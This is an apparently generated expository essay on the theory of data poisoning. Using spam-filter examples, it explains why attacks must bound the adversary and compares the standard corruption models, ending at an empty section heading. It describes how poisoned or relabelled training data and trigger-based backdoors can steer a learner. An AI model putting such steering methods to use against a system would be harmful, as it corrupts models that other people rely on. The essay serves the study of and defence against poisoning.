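# Why data poisoning attacks must bound the adversary, and how poisoned training data differs from the data a model meets in use

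## Learning from examples and what data poisoning changes

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the examples from which a machine learning model learns. A learning algorithm derives the model's rules from these examples, and the people who collect them often use sources they do not control, such as emails that users report as junk, files that strangers upload to a malware scanner, and text and images from the public web. Anyone who can add to those sources can influence the model without direct access to it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning attacks and defences from about 15 years of research.

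The harm an adversary can do by poisoning training data depends on how much of the data they can change, so it is hard to evaluate an attack or a defence without knowing that amount. To state it exactly, we need to describe what a learning algorithm can guarantee when nobody tampers with the data.

### The guarantee without an adversary

Take a spam filter. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an email and y is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The emails come from a source that nobody can describe in full, and the theory treats this source as a probability distribution P, unknown but fixed. P is the clean distribution: it generates the examples if nobody tampers with them. A target concept c, also unknown, gives each email its true label, so that y = c(x). The learning algorithm, or learner, receives a sample of m examples and returns a hypothesis h, which is a labelling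 rule from some set of rules that the learner can express. The error of h under P is the probability that h mislabels a fresh email:

err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from P.

Since c determines the label of every email, P also determines how often each pair (x, y) occurs. Wherever labels matter, P stands for the distribution of pairs.

The learner cannot compute this error because P is unknown, but it can count the mistakes each hypothesis makes on the training examples. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors, or has the lowest average loss, on those examples. Suppose the learner chooses among 20 rules, each of which flags every email containing a particular word. Of 1,000 training emails, 400 are spam, and the word "prize" appears in every spam email and in no legitimate one. The "prize" rule makes no errors and every other rule makes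 at least 300, so empirical risk minimisation chooses the "prize" rule.

The standard guarantee for how well a rule chosen like this will work on new emails is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. We first choose a tolerable error ε and a tolerable probability of failure δ. Given enough examples, a PAC learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error under P is below ε. The definition allows for failure because any sample can be unrepresentative. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines PAC learning so that the learner must succeed in this sense for every target concept in a given class and every distribution P. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of features and the size of the target concept.

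We can calculate the number of training emails the 20-word filter needs if we assume that one of its 20 rules is the target concept. Call a rule bad if its error is at least ε. Each training email comes from P, so a bad rule misclassifies it with probability at least ε. The probability that a bad rule classifies all m emails correctly is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are fewer than 20 bad rules, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes is below 20e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ when m reaches (1/ε) ln(20/δ), which rounds up to 153 emails for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

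This argument works only because each training email comes from P. The guarantee is about errors under P, the distribution of emails the filter will meet in use, but the chance of exposing a bad rule depends on the distribution of the training emails. If they come from some other distribution P′, a rule that is often wrong under P might never be wrong under P′, and then no number of examples would expose it.

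Diochnos builds the assumption into the definition, where the training examples and the inputs used to judge the hypothesis come from the same source, and he says it is usually crucial for rigorous results. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, adds that the usual check of a model on held-out test data also requires the training data, the test data and the data met at inference, when the trained model works on new inputs, to share one distribution. A developer who sets aside part of a poisoned collection as a test set will measure the error under P′ and may find nothing wrong.

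The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. As Papernot and colleagues point out, a hypothesis can be badly wrong on inputs that are rare under P and still score well. If it mislabels only inputs of probability zero, its measured accuracy is 100%.

### What the adversary changes

Suppose a spammer can edit the training emails. The string "xq7" occurs in no ordinary email, but it is one of the 20 words on the learner's list. The spammer replaces "prize" with "xq7" in k of the 400 spam emails. The "prize" rule now makes k errors on the training examples, and the "xq7" rule makes 400 − k. At k = 199, the learner still returns the "prize" rule and the filter works perfectly. If the spammer edits just two more of the thousand emails, so that k = 201, the learner returns the "xq7" rule. The spammer then goes back to writing "prize", every spam email gets through, and the filter is wrong on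 40% of all mail.

A larger collection poisoned in the same proportion would not help, because the learner would still choose the "xq7" rule. Papernot and colleagues make the general point that once the training data and the data met in use have different distributions, one can no longer assume that more training data reduces the error. In their example, a spammer plants a keyword in training spam and leaves it out of later spam.

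The size of the difference has a standard measure. The total variation distance between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, P′) = max over events A of |P(A) − P′(A)|.

The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. If we treat the proportions in the sample as probabilities, the event "the email contains xq7" has probability 0 under P and 0.201 under P′ at k = 201. No other event differs more in probability, so the distance is 0.201. The measure suits this subject because "the hypothesis mislabels the email" is itself an event, so the error of a given hypothesis can differ between P and P′ by at most the distance. The "xq7" rule reaches this limit, with error 0.199 on the poisoned data and 0.4 in use.

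Papernot and colleagues define poisoning as inserting, editing or removing training points in order to move the model's decision boundaries. NIST mentions only inserting and modifying. The choice of operation affects how many changes an attack needs and whether it is possible at all. The spammer above needed 201 edits. With insertion alone, the same result takes 401 new spam emails that contain "xq7" but not "prize", about 29% of the enlarged collection. With removal alone it is impossible, because the "prize" rule makes no mistakes on any subset of the clean emails, so no other rule can beat it.

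Poisoning does not require false labels either. The edited emails are all correctly labelled as spam, so a person who checked every label would find nothing to correct. Label-flipping attacks change only the labels, while clean-label attacks leave them unchanged. NIST considers clean-label attacks realistic when the attacker does not control the labels, as when an attacker submits files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software labels them.

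Much of the mathematics comes from older work on learning from noisy data. Papernot and colleagues treat poisoning as an instance of that problem, but Diochnos distinguishes the two. In his usage, noise means that chance decides which examples an adversary may corrupt, while a poisoner has a limit set in advance on how many examples to corrupt and chooses which ones, as the spammer did in leaving the 600 legitimate emails alone.

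### What the adversary wants

The survey by Cinà and colleagues sorts poisoning attacks by aim. The oldest aim is to reduce accuracy in general, which they call indiscriminate poisoning. NIST describes an attack in which Nelson and colleagues added spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail to a spam filter's training data. The filter then began to flag legitimate messages, which leads people to switch a filter off. NIST considers such attacks usually detectable because ordinary performance figures drop sharply.

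Targeted poisoning causes errors only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu and colleagues in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to images with the patch. To use a backdoor, the attacker also needs some control over the inputs the trained model receives, so that the trigger can be added to them.

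Attacks with these narrower aims can succeed without violating the PAC guarantee. If one company's invoices make up one email in 10,000, blocking them all adds only 0.0001 to a filter's error under P. Inputs with an unusual trigger may have almost no probability under P. A filter can therefore meet its target of ε = 0.05 and still carry a backdoor, so a theorem that limits the error under P gives little protection against an adversary who wants just one message to get through.

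Evasion attacks alter a model's inputs at inference but leave the model and its training data unchanged. For example, a spammer can add friendly words to a message to get it past a trained filter without poisoning the filter.

### Three claims in one passage

In the space of a few sentences, Papernot and colleagues make three claims on which much of the reasoning about poisoning rests:

1. An unbounded adversary can make the learner learn any function whatever, which leaves the system useless.
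2. For that reason, all the attacks in their survey put a bound on the adversary.
3. In the PAC model, changes to the training data amount to a change in the distribution that generated the data, so that the distributions used for training and for inference no longer match.

They call the claim about the unbounded adversary "somewhat obvious" and give no proof. As worded, it is a little too strong. The 20-word learner can return only one of its 20 rules, so no manipulation of the data can make it return a two-word rule. "Any function" therefore has to mean any function the learner can express. "Unbounded" also needs to be defined, because the result depends on which changes the adversary may make. An adversary who may insert unlimited examples can defeat the "prize" rule, but one who may only remove examples cannot make another rule beat it, no matter how many they remove.

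The claim that researchers must bound the adversary partly describes what they do. The reasoning behind it is sound if an unbounded adversary always wins, because every defence would then fail equally and researchers could not compare them. But it leaves open which quantity to limit. The spam example suggests limiting the share of emails the adversary can edit, which is only one option.

The claim about distributions is the most useful of the three, because it would let results about mismatched distributions apply to poisoning, but it also needs the most care. Suppose the spammer tosses a coin to decide whether to edit each spam email. Then the training emails are independent draws from a single distribution P′, and the claim is true. Suppose instead that the spammer reads all 1,000 emails before deciding which to edit. What happens to one email then depends on the others, and there may be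 no distribution from which the 1,000 are independent draws. Diochnos has a separate notation for samples that the corrupted source supplies all at once, so that their examples may depend on each other.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues kept the passage almost word for word in the 2018 IEEE version of *SoK*, but dropped "in the PAC model" from the claim about distributions. That phrase limited the claim, because the basic PAC model assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution. Without that condition, the claim also covers adversaries who look at the sample before they act.

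## Why an adversary without limits defeats every learner

If an "unbounded" adversary is one that writes the entire training set, the proof that it always wins is short. The adversary can give the learner the same data whatever the truth is, so the learner can't use the data to learn what is true.

### When the adversary controls all the data

Take two concepts, c₁ and c₂, either of which could be the true rule for labelling emails. Let d be the probability that they disagree on a fresh email:

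d = Pr[c₁(x) ≠ c₂(x)].

The adversary picks one data set S and delivers it whether c₁ or c₂ is true. The learner then returns a hypothesis h. If the learner makes random choices, h may vary from run to run, but the probability of each possible h depends only on S, so it is the same in both cases.

Write err₁(h) for the error of h if c₁ is true, and err₂(h) for its error if c₂ is true. On an email where the concepts disagree, h cannot agree with both, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Therefore

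err₁(h) + err₂(h) ≥ d,

and at least one of the two errors is d/2 or more. For a learner that makes random choices, the same holds for the average errors. The size of S does not appear in the inequality, so more data cannot help. Neither can a better algorithm, or even a full description of the adversary's plan.

In the spam example, suppose the true rule were that emails containing "xq7" are spam. Ordinary mail never contains that string, so every ordinary email would be legitimate. The "prize" and "xq7" rules would then disagree on the 40% of emails that contain "prize". An adversary who controls the whole training set can therefore force an error of at least 20% under one of the two rules.

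The bound is highest for a concept and its opposite. Let c₁ label an email as spam exactly when it contains "prize", and let c₂ label it as spam exactly when it does not. Then d = 1, and since there are only two labels, any hypothesis's errors under c₁ and c₂ sum to 1. For example, a filter with an error of 0.05 under c₁ has an error of 0.95 under c₂. If a learner has to allow for both concepts, its worst-case error is therefore at least one half, which it can achieve by tossing a coin for each email.

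In PAC terms, if the target error ε is at most d/2, a learner that reaches the target with probability 1 − δ when c₁ is true must miss it with probability at least 1 − δ when c₂ is true. Diochnos applies this reasoning, under the name "method of induced distributions", to an adversary who controls only a small share of the data.

The adversary in this proof needs no computing power and no knowledge of the true concept, because it only sends one fixed file. *On Fundamental Limits of Robust Learning* (Feng, 2017) considers an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the true concept, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but who can corrupt each example only with a fixed probability below one half. Learning is still possible against that adversary if the probability is low enough, so the bound that matters here is the one on control over the data.

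### Useless learning and steering

The proof shows that an unbounded adversary can make learning useless for any learner. It does not show that the adversary can also install a function of their choice, which I will call steering. Whether steering is possible depends on how the learner works. Papernot and colleagues conflate the two outcomes in their claim about the unbounded adversary.

A filter that marks every email as legitimate, whatever its training data contain, is immune to poisoning only because it learns nothing. It is wrong on 40% of the mail in our example, and it would still mark every email as legitimate if all mail were spam.

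An adversary can steer a learner to a chosen function only if the learner follows its data and can represent that function. Empirical risk minimisation over the 20 word rules meets both conditions. A single training email that contains "xq7" and none of the other 19 words, labelled as spam, makes it select the "xq7" rule, because only that rule matches the label. The adversary can do the same with any other finite set of rules. For each rival rule, it includes one input on which the rival disagrees with the chosen rule, and it labels every input as the chosen rule would. The chosen rule is then the only one that makes no mistakes on the training data.

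*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes the same problem for a well-meaning teacher, who knows the student's learning algorithm and looks for the smallest training set that will make it produce a target model. The paper lists training-set poisoning as one application. The teacher can teach only models that the algorithm returns for some data set, and the filter that passes everything has just one such model. Steering also requires some knowledge of the algorithm, whereas the fixed file in the proof works against every algorithm.

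An adversary who can add unlimited examples does not need to delete the clean ones. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* for learners that minimise a convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, with a suitable penalty on extreme parameter values. For any target model that such a learner can attain, the adversary can add examples that bring the trained model as close to the target as they like. The target may fit the clean examples badly, but its extra loss on them is fixed, so it matters less as the adversary adds more examples. Suya and colleagues also give a lower bound on how many examples the adversary must add, which shows that some targets provably require more added examples than others.

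Some models are out of reach altogether. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, work with the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss changes as the parameters change and which averages to zero over the training data when the loss is at its minimum. In their definition, an adversary with corruption rate η can reach a model w if some choice of poisoned examples satisfies

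(1 − η) g_clean(w) + η g_poison(w) = 0,

where each g is an average gradient at w. Full control means η = 1, so the clean data drop out of the equation. Even then, if no distribution of examples has an average gradient of zero at w, no training data can produce w.

### Half the data is enough

The adversary does not need the whole training set to make learning useless. Let P₁ be the distribution of labelled emails if c₁ is true, and P₂ the distribution if c₂ is true, with the same emails in both. Suppose the adversary controls each training example with probability one half. If c₁ is true, they fill their half with examples from P₂, and if c₂ is true, with examples from P₁. In both cases the training distribution is

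P′ = ½P₁ + ½P₂.

The data again carry no information about which concept is true, so the inequality for the two errors still applies. With the "prize" rule and its opposite, every email is labeled spam as often as it is labeled legitimate. Unlike the adversary who sends a fixed file, this one has to know the true concept to imitate the rival concept.

An adversary who controls more than half the data is at least as strong as one who controls exactly half because, as Diochnos points out in his version of the argument, they can return honest examples for the excess. An adversary who controls less than half can't balance the evidence on every email, but they can still balance it on rare ones, so the learner can't achieve very small errors.

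The same symmetry appears when a learner estimates an average. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a data set in which half the points are real and half are fake. If the fake points have the same distribution as the real ones but with the mean shifted far away, nobody can tell from the data which half is real.

### When one bad value is enough

Some learning procedures are unsafe even when the adversary controls only one example, rather than half of a large data set. Suppose a sample consists of 1,000 zeros and the adversary replaces one of them with 1,000,000. The mean rises from 0 to 1,000, while the median, the middle value, stays at 0. In a larger sample, the adversary can shift the mean just as far by using a larger number.

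Robust statistics, which studies estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong, measures this difference with the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the usual definition for finite samples, which they take from Donoho and Huber (1983). The breakdown point is k/n, where n is the number of values in the sample and k is the smallest number the adversary must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the mean, or 0.001 in our example, and one half for the median, because the adversary has to alter 500 of the 1,000 values.

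Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis. In a comment on Davies and Gather's paper (Hampel, 2005), he recalls that he had approximations for the effect of slight contamination and wanted to know how far he could trust them. As a rule of thumb, he found them very accurate for contamination up to about a quarter of the breakdown point.

The median's value of one half is the highest possible for any translation-equivariant estimator, meaning one whose estimate rises by a constant when every value in the sample rises by that constant. Suppose the clean sample contains 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 twice each. The adversary can add a large number L to one copy of each value, or subtract L from one copy of each. The first corrupted sample is the second shifted up by L, so the two estimates differ by exactly L. At least one of them is therefore L/2 or more away from the clean estimate,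 and the adversary can make L as large as it likes. This is the same reasoning as in the half-control argument, with two possible locations in place of two concepts.

If we drop equivariance, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to achieve. An estimator that always returns 0 never moves, like the filter that passes every email. Davies and Gather also construct an estimator that uses its data, by clipping a least-squares estimate (a standard way to fit a line) to the range from −n to n, where n is the number of data points. By the definition it never breaks down, and it still converges to the right answer as clean data accumulate. Hampel objected to this example as a play with asymptotics. If we clip the mean of our 1,000 values in the same way, the poisoned estimate is still 1,000, so a high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage but can still allow large damage.

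The breakdown point can also fall as the number of variables grows. According to Hampel, Maronna showed in 1976 that for a natural family of estimators it is at most about one divided by the number of variables, or 1% with 100 variables. Limiting the adversary to 5% of the data would then protect the median of a single variable but not these estimators. Procedures that discount distant points do not always do better. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) covers a broad family of estimators that includes the mean and the median, and reports that those that give almost no weight to very distant points generally have breakdown points below one half.

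The share of poisoned data an adversary needs also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues show that if the poisoned values have no limit, an adversary can steer least-squares regression to any chosen model with any positive share of poisoned data. A single example can have a gradient of any size, so a few extreme examples can cancel the gradient of all the clean data. Logistic regression, a common classification method, is harder to steer because its loss limits each example's gradient in one direction. Measured along the target's parameters, a poisoned example's gradient cannot fall below about −0.28. If the clean data have an average gradient of 0.14 in that direction, the adversary needs at least half as many poisoned examples as clean ones, or a third of the mixture, to produce the target.

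The definition needs adapting for classifiers, because their error cannot exceed 1 and so cannot move arbitrarily far. One option is to use the lowest corruption rate at which the adversary can force an error of one half. If a concept and its opposite are both possible, the half-control argument shows that this rate cannot exceed one half for any learner. How far below one half it falls depends on the learner, so judging whether a bound on the adversary is tight enough requires knowing which learner will be used.

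### When most of the data is bad

Charikar and colleagues found two ways to learn something even when the adversary controls most of the data, a case the half-control argument might suggest is hopeless. The share of genuine examples, α = 1 − η, may then be well below one half.

One option is for the learner to return a short list of candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. This is called list-decodable learning, which Charikar and colleagues credit to Balcan and colleagues (2008). In the "prize" example, the list would contain the rule and its opposite, one of which is right. The impossibility proof still stands because it applies to learners that commit to a single answer, and this learner has no way to determine which entry to use.

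List-decodable learning also needs a bound on the adversary. If 10% of the data is genuine, the adversary can use the other 90% to imitate nine false answers as convincingly as the true one. If the ten answers are far apart, the learner's list needs at least ten entries to be sure of including the true one. In general, if a fraction α of the data is genuine, the list needs at least about 1/α entries, a number that grows without limit as α approaches zero.

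The list can stay short because the adversary needs data to make each false answer plausible. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an argument that goes back to Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. Suppose a fraction α of the data is genuine and follows a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. A candidate mean is plausible only if the normal distribution around it, multiplied by α, fits underneath the distribution of all the data. Take several plausible candidates that are so far apart that at least half of each one's distribution falls in a separate region. Each region must hold at least α/2 of all the data, and the regions do not overlap, so there can be at most 2/α such candidates. If 10% of the data is genuine, there can be at most 20, however the adversary arranges the other 90%.

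The argument relies on knowing the shape of the genuine data. Charikar and colleagues assume only that its variance in every direction is at most σ², and they estimate its mean to within roughly σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors. They still need some assumption of this kind, because without one any tenth of the data could be the genuine tenth.

The other way is to check a few examples by hand. In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the learner has a large untrusted data set and a small set of examples known to come from the clean distribution. The learner can use the untrusted data to make a list of m candidates, then choose among them using on the order of log m trusted examples. If the candidates are the "prize" rule and its opposite, one verified email is enough to choose between them.

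The impossibility proof assumes that the learner receives the same data whichever concept is true. Trusted examples break that assumption because the adversary cannot alter them, so they differ depending on which concept is true. The untrusted data must still include some genuine data to help the learner. Charikar and colleagues note that untrusted data about which nothing is known do not reduce the number of trusted examples the learner needs.

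Later work has improved the accuracy of the list. Chen and colleagues report that earlier efficient algorithms for the normal distribution had errors of at least about √(log(1/α)) times the spread, even for the best entry on the list. They proved that a longer list can achieve any error ε, measured as the distance from the true mean in units of the spread. The length it needs is

exp(C · log²(1/α) / ε²)

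for some constant C, and they also proved that no method can do with a list of a smaller order in the exponent. The length does not depend on the number of variables, and neither does the number of trusted examples needed to choose from the list. That number is proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴, while trusted examples alone would have to grow in number with the variables.

The theorem's practical value is less clear. It establishes how the list grows, but the length is exponential in log²(1/α)/ε² times a constant C. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, which Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, log²(1/α)/ε² is about 19,000, so the list would be too long for anyone to write down.

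### Why a security claim needs a bound

Papernot and colleagues say that the security of any system is measured against the goals and capabilities of the adversary it is designed to resist. The impossibility proof shows that this is necessary for poisoning. Suppose two teams each offer a defended spam filter without stating a bound on the adversary. If the true rule could be a concept or its opposite, each filter has a worst-case error of at least one half, which is no better than a coin toss. Neither filter therefore has a useful guarantee that an experiment could compare with the other's.

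Once the adversary is bounded, some defences work better than others. An adversary who can alter one of 1,000 values can move the mean arbitrarily far, but not the median. One who can alter 500 can move both arbitrarily far. The median is therefore the better defence only when the adversary can alter between 1 and 499 values, and only if the aim is to avoid arbitrarily large errors. We can test a claim that a system is "robust to poisoning" once it specifies the number or share of examples the adversary controls, what the adversary may do to them, and how much error counts as failure.

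Researchers who report an attack also need to state what share of the training data they poisoned. Lu and colleagues argue that published results on poisoning look inconsistent partly because researchers poisoned different shares of the training data. An attack that barely affects a classifier at one share may reach its target at a higher one, so readers can learn little about the classifier from the attack's success or failure unless they know the share.

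## How attacks are bounded

A limit on the adversary's share of the training data doesn't fully specify what they can do. An adversary who controls 20% of the examples might be able to rewrite them completely or only change their labels. They might choose which examples to corrupt or be given a random selection, and they might act before or after seeing the rest of the data. Researchers have defined bounds for most of these combinations, and several of the bounds have more than one name.

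An example with ten training emails shows how the bounds differ. Each email has one feature x, the percentage of its words in capital letters, and the true rule is that an email is spam if x is above 50.

| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| Spam? | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

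The learner uses a rule of the form "spam if x is above t" and chooses the threshold t that gives the fewest errors. If a range of thresholds does equally well, it takes the midpoint. On the clean emails the best range runs from 45 to 55, so the learner picks t = 50, which is the true rule. The adversary wants a higher threshold so that more spam gets through. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary controls either two of the ten emails or each email with probability η = 0.2.

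### Changes to labels

The mildest bound replaces the adversary with chance. Under random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, each label flips independently with a probability η below one half. Suppose the labels of emails 3 and 9 flip, so that email 3 is labeled spam and email 9 legitimate. The true rule now makes two errors on the training data, but every rule outside the range from 45 to 55 makes at least three, so the learner still picks t = 50.

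Diochnos describes a variant called malicious classification noise, in which coin tosses select the emails but an adversary decides whether to flip each selected email's label. The adversary can base this decision on earlier examples. If the tosses selected emails 3 and 9, the adversary would flip only the label of email 9, because falsely labeling email 3 as spam would not help raise the threshold. Flipping the label of email 9 alone would still not move the threshold.

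The adversary is much stronger if they can also choose which emails to relabel. If they relabel emails 8 and 9 as legitimate, a threshold between 80 and 95 makes one error (on email 7), while the true rule makes two. The learner picks t = 87.5, which would let through three of the four original spam emails. Learning theorists call this nasty classification noise when the adversary sees the sample before choosing. In the oblivious version, called agnostic noise, the adversary must choose a false labelling rule g before the sample is drawn, and g can disagree with the true concept on at most a share η of emails drawn from P. For example, g could label every email with x between 60 and 90 as legitimate, provided that such emails make up no more than 20% of the mail. The number of these emails among the ten then depends on chance.

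### Changes to whole examples

Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964 lets the adversary add examples but not touch the clean ones. The learner receives independent draws from

P′ = (1 − η)P + ηE,

where the adversary chooses the outlier distribution E in advance. In the adaptive version, the adversary sees the clean sample and then adds examples to it. If they add two legitimate emails with x = 64, a threshold between 64 and 65 makes one error and the true rule makes two, so only email 7 gets through. To get email 8 through as well they would need a third addition, because a threshold above 65 makes two errors, as many as the true rule makes on the two added emails.

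Papers measure the amount of added data in different ways. If an attacker adds two emails to ten, the additions make up one sixth of the final sample, so η is about 0.17. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) states the budget as a share of the clean data, which would make it 20%. A budget of b on this measure corresponds to η = b/(1 + b). The two measures are nearly equal at 1%, but a budget of 100% means η = 0.5.

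Under the opposite bound, subtractive contamination, the adversary can only remove data. If the adversary deletes emails 7 and 8, every threshold from 45 to 80 fits the remaining emails, and the learner picks 62.5. Email 7 would then get through, even though the adversary added nothing false to the data.

Leslie Valiant proposed malicious noise in 1985. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which examples arrive one at a time and, for each one, a coin comes up heads with probability η. On heads, the adversary may replace both the email and its label with anything they like. They know the earlier examples but not the later ones. If the coin comes up heads for emails 3 and 9 again, the adversary has to choose a replacement for email 3 before emails 4 to 10 exist. If they use a legitimate email with x = 64 both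 times, the learner picks a threshold between 64 and 65, as it did with two additions. The results are similar because an adversary who cannot choose which examples to replace cannot get rid of the clean examples that limit the attack. In a stronger version, the adversary sees the whole sample and all the coin tosses before replacing anything, but the tosses still determine which examples they can replace.

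Nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz defined in 2002, lets the adversary see the whole clean sample and then choose which examples to replace. Statisticians call the same bound strong contamination. Here the adversary could replace emails 8 and 9 with two legitimate emails at x = 94. A threshold between 94 and 95 then makes one error, while the true rule makes two. Relabelling the same two emails also let three spam emails through, so in this example being able to rewrite the emails only gives the adversary more control over where the threshold lands.

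Definitions of nasty noise differ on how many examples the adversary replaces. One version allows exactly the share η, rounded down to a whole number. In the version that Blanc and colleagues use, the number must follow a binomial distribution, as it would if each example were replaced independently with probability η. The adversary can still choose which datasets get more replacements, as long as the numbers follow that distribution overall. With ten emails and η = 0.2, a binomial count is zero about 11% of the time and four or more about 12% of the time, so the adversary can benefit from this choice. With 10,000 emails, the count almost always lies between 1,880 and 2,120, and the two versions are nearly the same.

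A bound can also limit the number of replaced examples rather than their share. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary replace up to k training examples with arbitrary others. With k = 2, this allows the same edits to our ten emails as nasty noise with a fixed count. The two bounds differ as the data set grows. With 10,000 examples, k = 2 still allows only two replacements, or 0.02%, while a 20% share allows 2,000.

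### Small changes to many examples

All the bounds so far limit how many examples the adversary can corrupt, but most allow any change to those examples. In a second model, Sosnin and colleagues limit both the number of examples that may change and how far each feature may move. An adversary who cannot change the features can only flip labels, and one who cannot change the labels is limited to clean-label attacks.

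Suppose the adversary may alter every email, but may move x by at most 10 points and may not change the labels. They can raise email 10 from 95 to 100 and every other email by 10. The highest legitimate email is then at 45 + 10 = 55 and the lowest spam email at 55 + 10 = 65, so the learner picks t = 60, and an unaltered email with x = 55 gets through. Under any of the earlier bounds, corrupting 100% of the sample would have made learning hopeless, but this shift moves the threshold by only 10 points.

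Lu and colleagues point out that this bound suits cases where the "adversary" owns the data and doesn't want anyone to train on it. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples. Artists use related tools, such as Glaze, to slightly alter their pictures before publishing them. Lu and colleagues also cite the objection of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that the approach gives a false sense of security.

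The table puts the bounds side by side. The situations in the last column are illustrations.

| Bound | What the adversary may change | Who picks the examples | Does the adversary see the sample first? | Realistic situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Nothing; labels flip by chance | Chance | No | Annotators who misclick at a steady rate |
| Agnostic noise | Labels | The adversary, by a rule fixed in advance | No | A labelling firm whose instructions are wrong for one kind of email |
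| Nasty classification noise | Labels | The adversary | Yes | A dishonest annotator who can read the whole file |
| Huber contamination | Nothing existing; may add examples | Nobody; the clean examples stay | No (yes in the adaptive version) | Someone who publishes pages for web crawlers to collect |
| Malicious noise | Whole examples | Chance | Only the earlier examples | A stream of user reports in which some accounts belong to the attacker |
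| Nasty noise | Whole examples | The adversary | Yes | An intruder who can edit the stored training set |
| Fixed number k | Whole examples | The adversary | Yes | An insider who can alter a few records before anyone notices |
| Small feature changes | Features, within a set distance | The adversary, who may pick all of them | Yes | Artists who alter their pictures before publishing them |

An adversary may know more than the sample. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the adversary also knows the model's architecture, its starting parameters and the order in which training uses the examples. Lu and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge for attacks on overall accuracy. At the highest level, the attacker knows the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. At the next, which they call a training-only attack, the attacker knows all of these except the test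 data. At the lowest, the attacker knows only the training data, and Lu and colleagues found that existing attacks of this kind are weak against deep neural networks. Assuming full knowledge is the cautious choice for a defender, but an attack that needs it may be of little use to a real attacker.

### A price for every change

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, fit most of these bounds into one definition. They give every possible change a price. The Valiant here is Gregory Valiant, and the paper writes the price as ρ(x, y). Since x and y already stand for an email and its label, let z be a complete example, email and label together, and let ρ(z, z′) be the cost of changing z into z′. Leaving an example alone costs nothing, and a forbidden change has infinite cost. An adaptive adversary who sees the sample z₁, …, z_m may turn it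 into any sample z₁′, …, z_m′ whose average cost is at most 1:

(1/m) · [ρ(z₁, z₁′) + … + ρ(z_m, z_m′)] ≤ 1.

For nasty noise with a fixed count, every change has the same price:

ρ(z, z′) = 0 if z′ = z, and 1/η otherwise.

At η = 0.2, each change costs 5. With ten emails and an average cost of 1 per email, the adversary has a total budget of 10, which is enough for two changes.

For label changes chosen by the adversary, the price depends on what they change:

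ρ(z, z′) = 0 if z′ = z; 1/η if only the label differs; ∞ if the email differs.

Huber's model needs an extra device, because adding an example doesn't change an existing one. Blanc and Valiant introduce a blank, ∅, and let the sample arrive with a share η of blanks in it. The adversary may fill the blanks for nothing and may do nothing else:

ρ(z, z′) = 0 if z′ = z or z = ∅, and ∞ otherwise.

In this case the number of blanks limits the attacker, and the budget has no effect. To remove an example, the attacker does the reverse and turns it into a blank, which counts as 1/η against the budget.

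An oblivious adversary has the same cost function but must choose a distribution P′ before the sample is drawn. It must be possible to pair each draw z from P with a draw z′ from P′ so that the expected cost is at most 1. With the nasty-noise cost function, the expected cost is 1/η times the probability that z and z′ differ. The smallest such probability over all pairings is the total variation distance, so the condition reduces to TV(P, P′) ≤ η. This adversary has to meet the limit only on average, so a particular sample of ten emails may contain three or four corrupted ones, whereas the adaptive adversary may never corrupt more than two.

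The definition also covers cases that Blanc and Valiant do not list. A price of 0 for moving x by up to 10 points and ∞ for any other change limits the adversary to small feature changes. If the price is instead the distance moved divided by 10, the adversary may move the emails by 10 points on average. The adversary then has 100 points to distribute and could use 90 to move email 1 from 5 to 95. A limit of k replacements corresponds to a price of m/k per replacement, which rises with the size of the data set. If the limit is on the share of emails replaced, the price stays constant.

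Under malicious noise, coin flips determine which examples the adversary may replace, and the adversary sees only part of the sample. Blanc and Valiant place malicious noise between the oblivious and the adaptive adversary. They prove that, given a large enough sample, seeing the data first helps the adversary little.

### Noise or poisoning?

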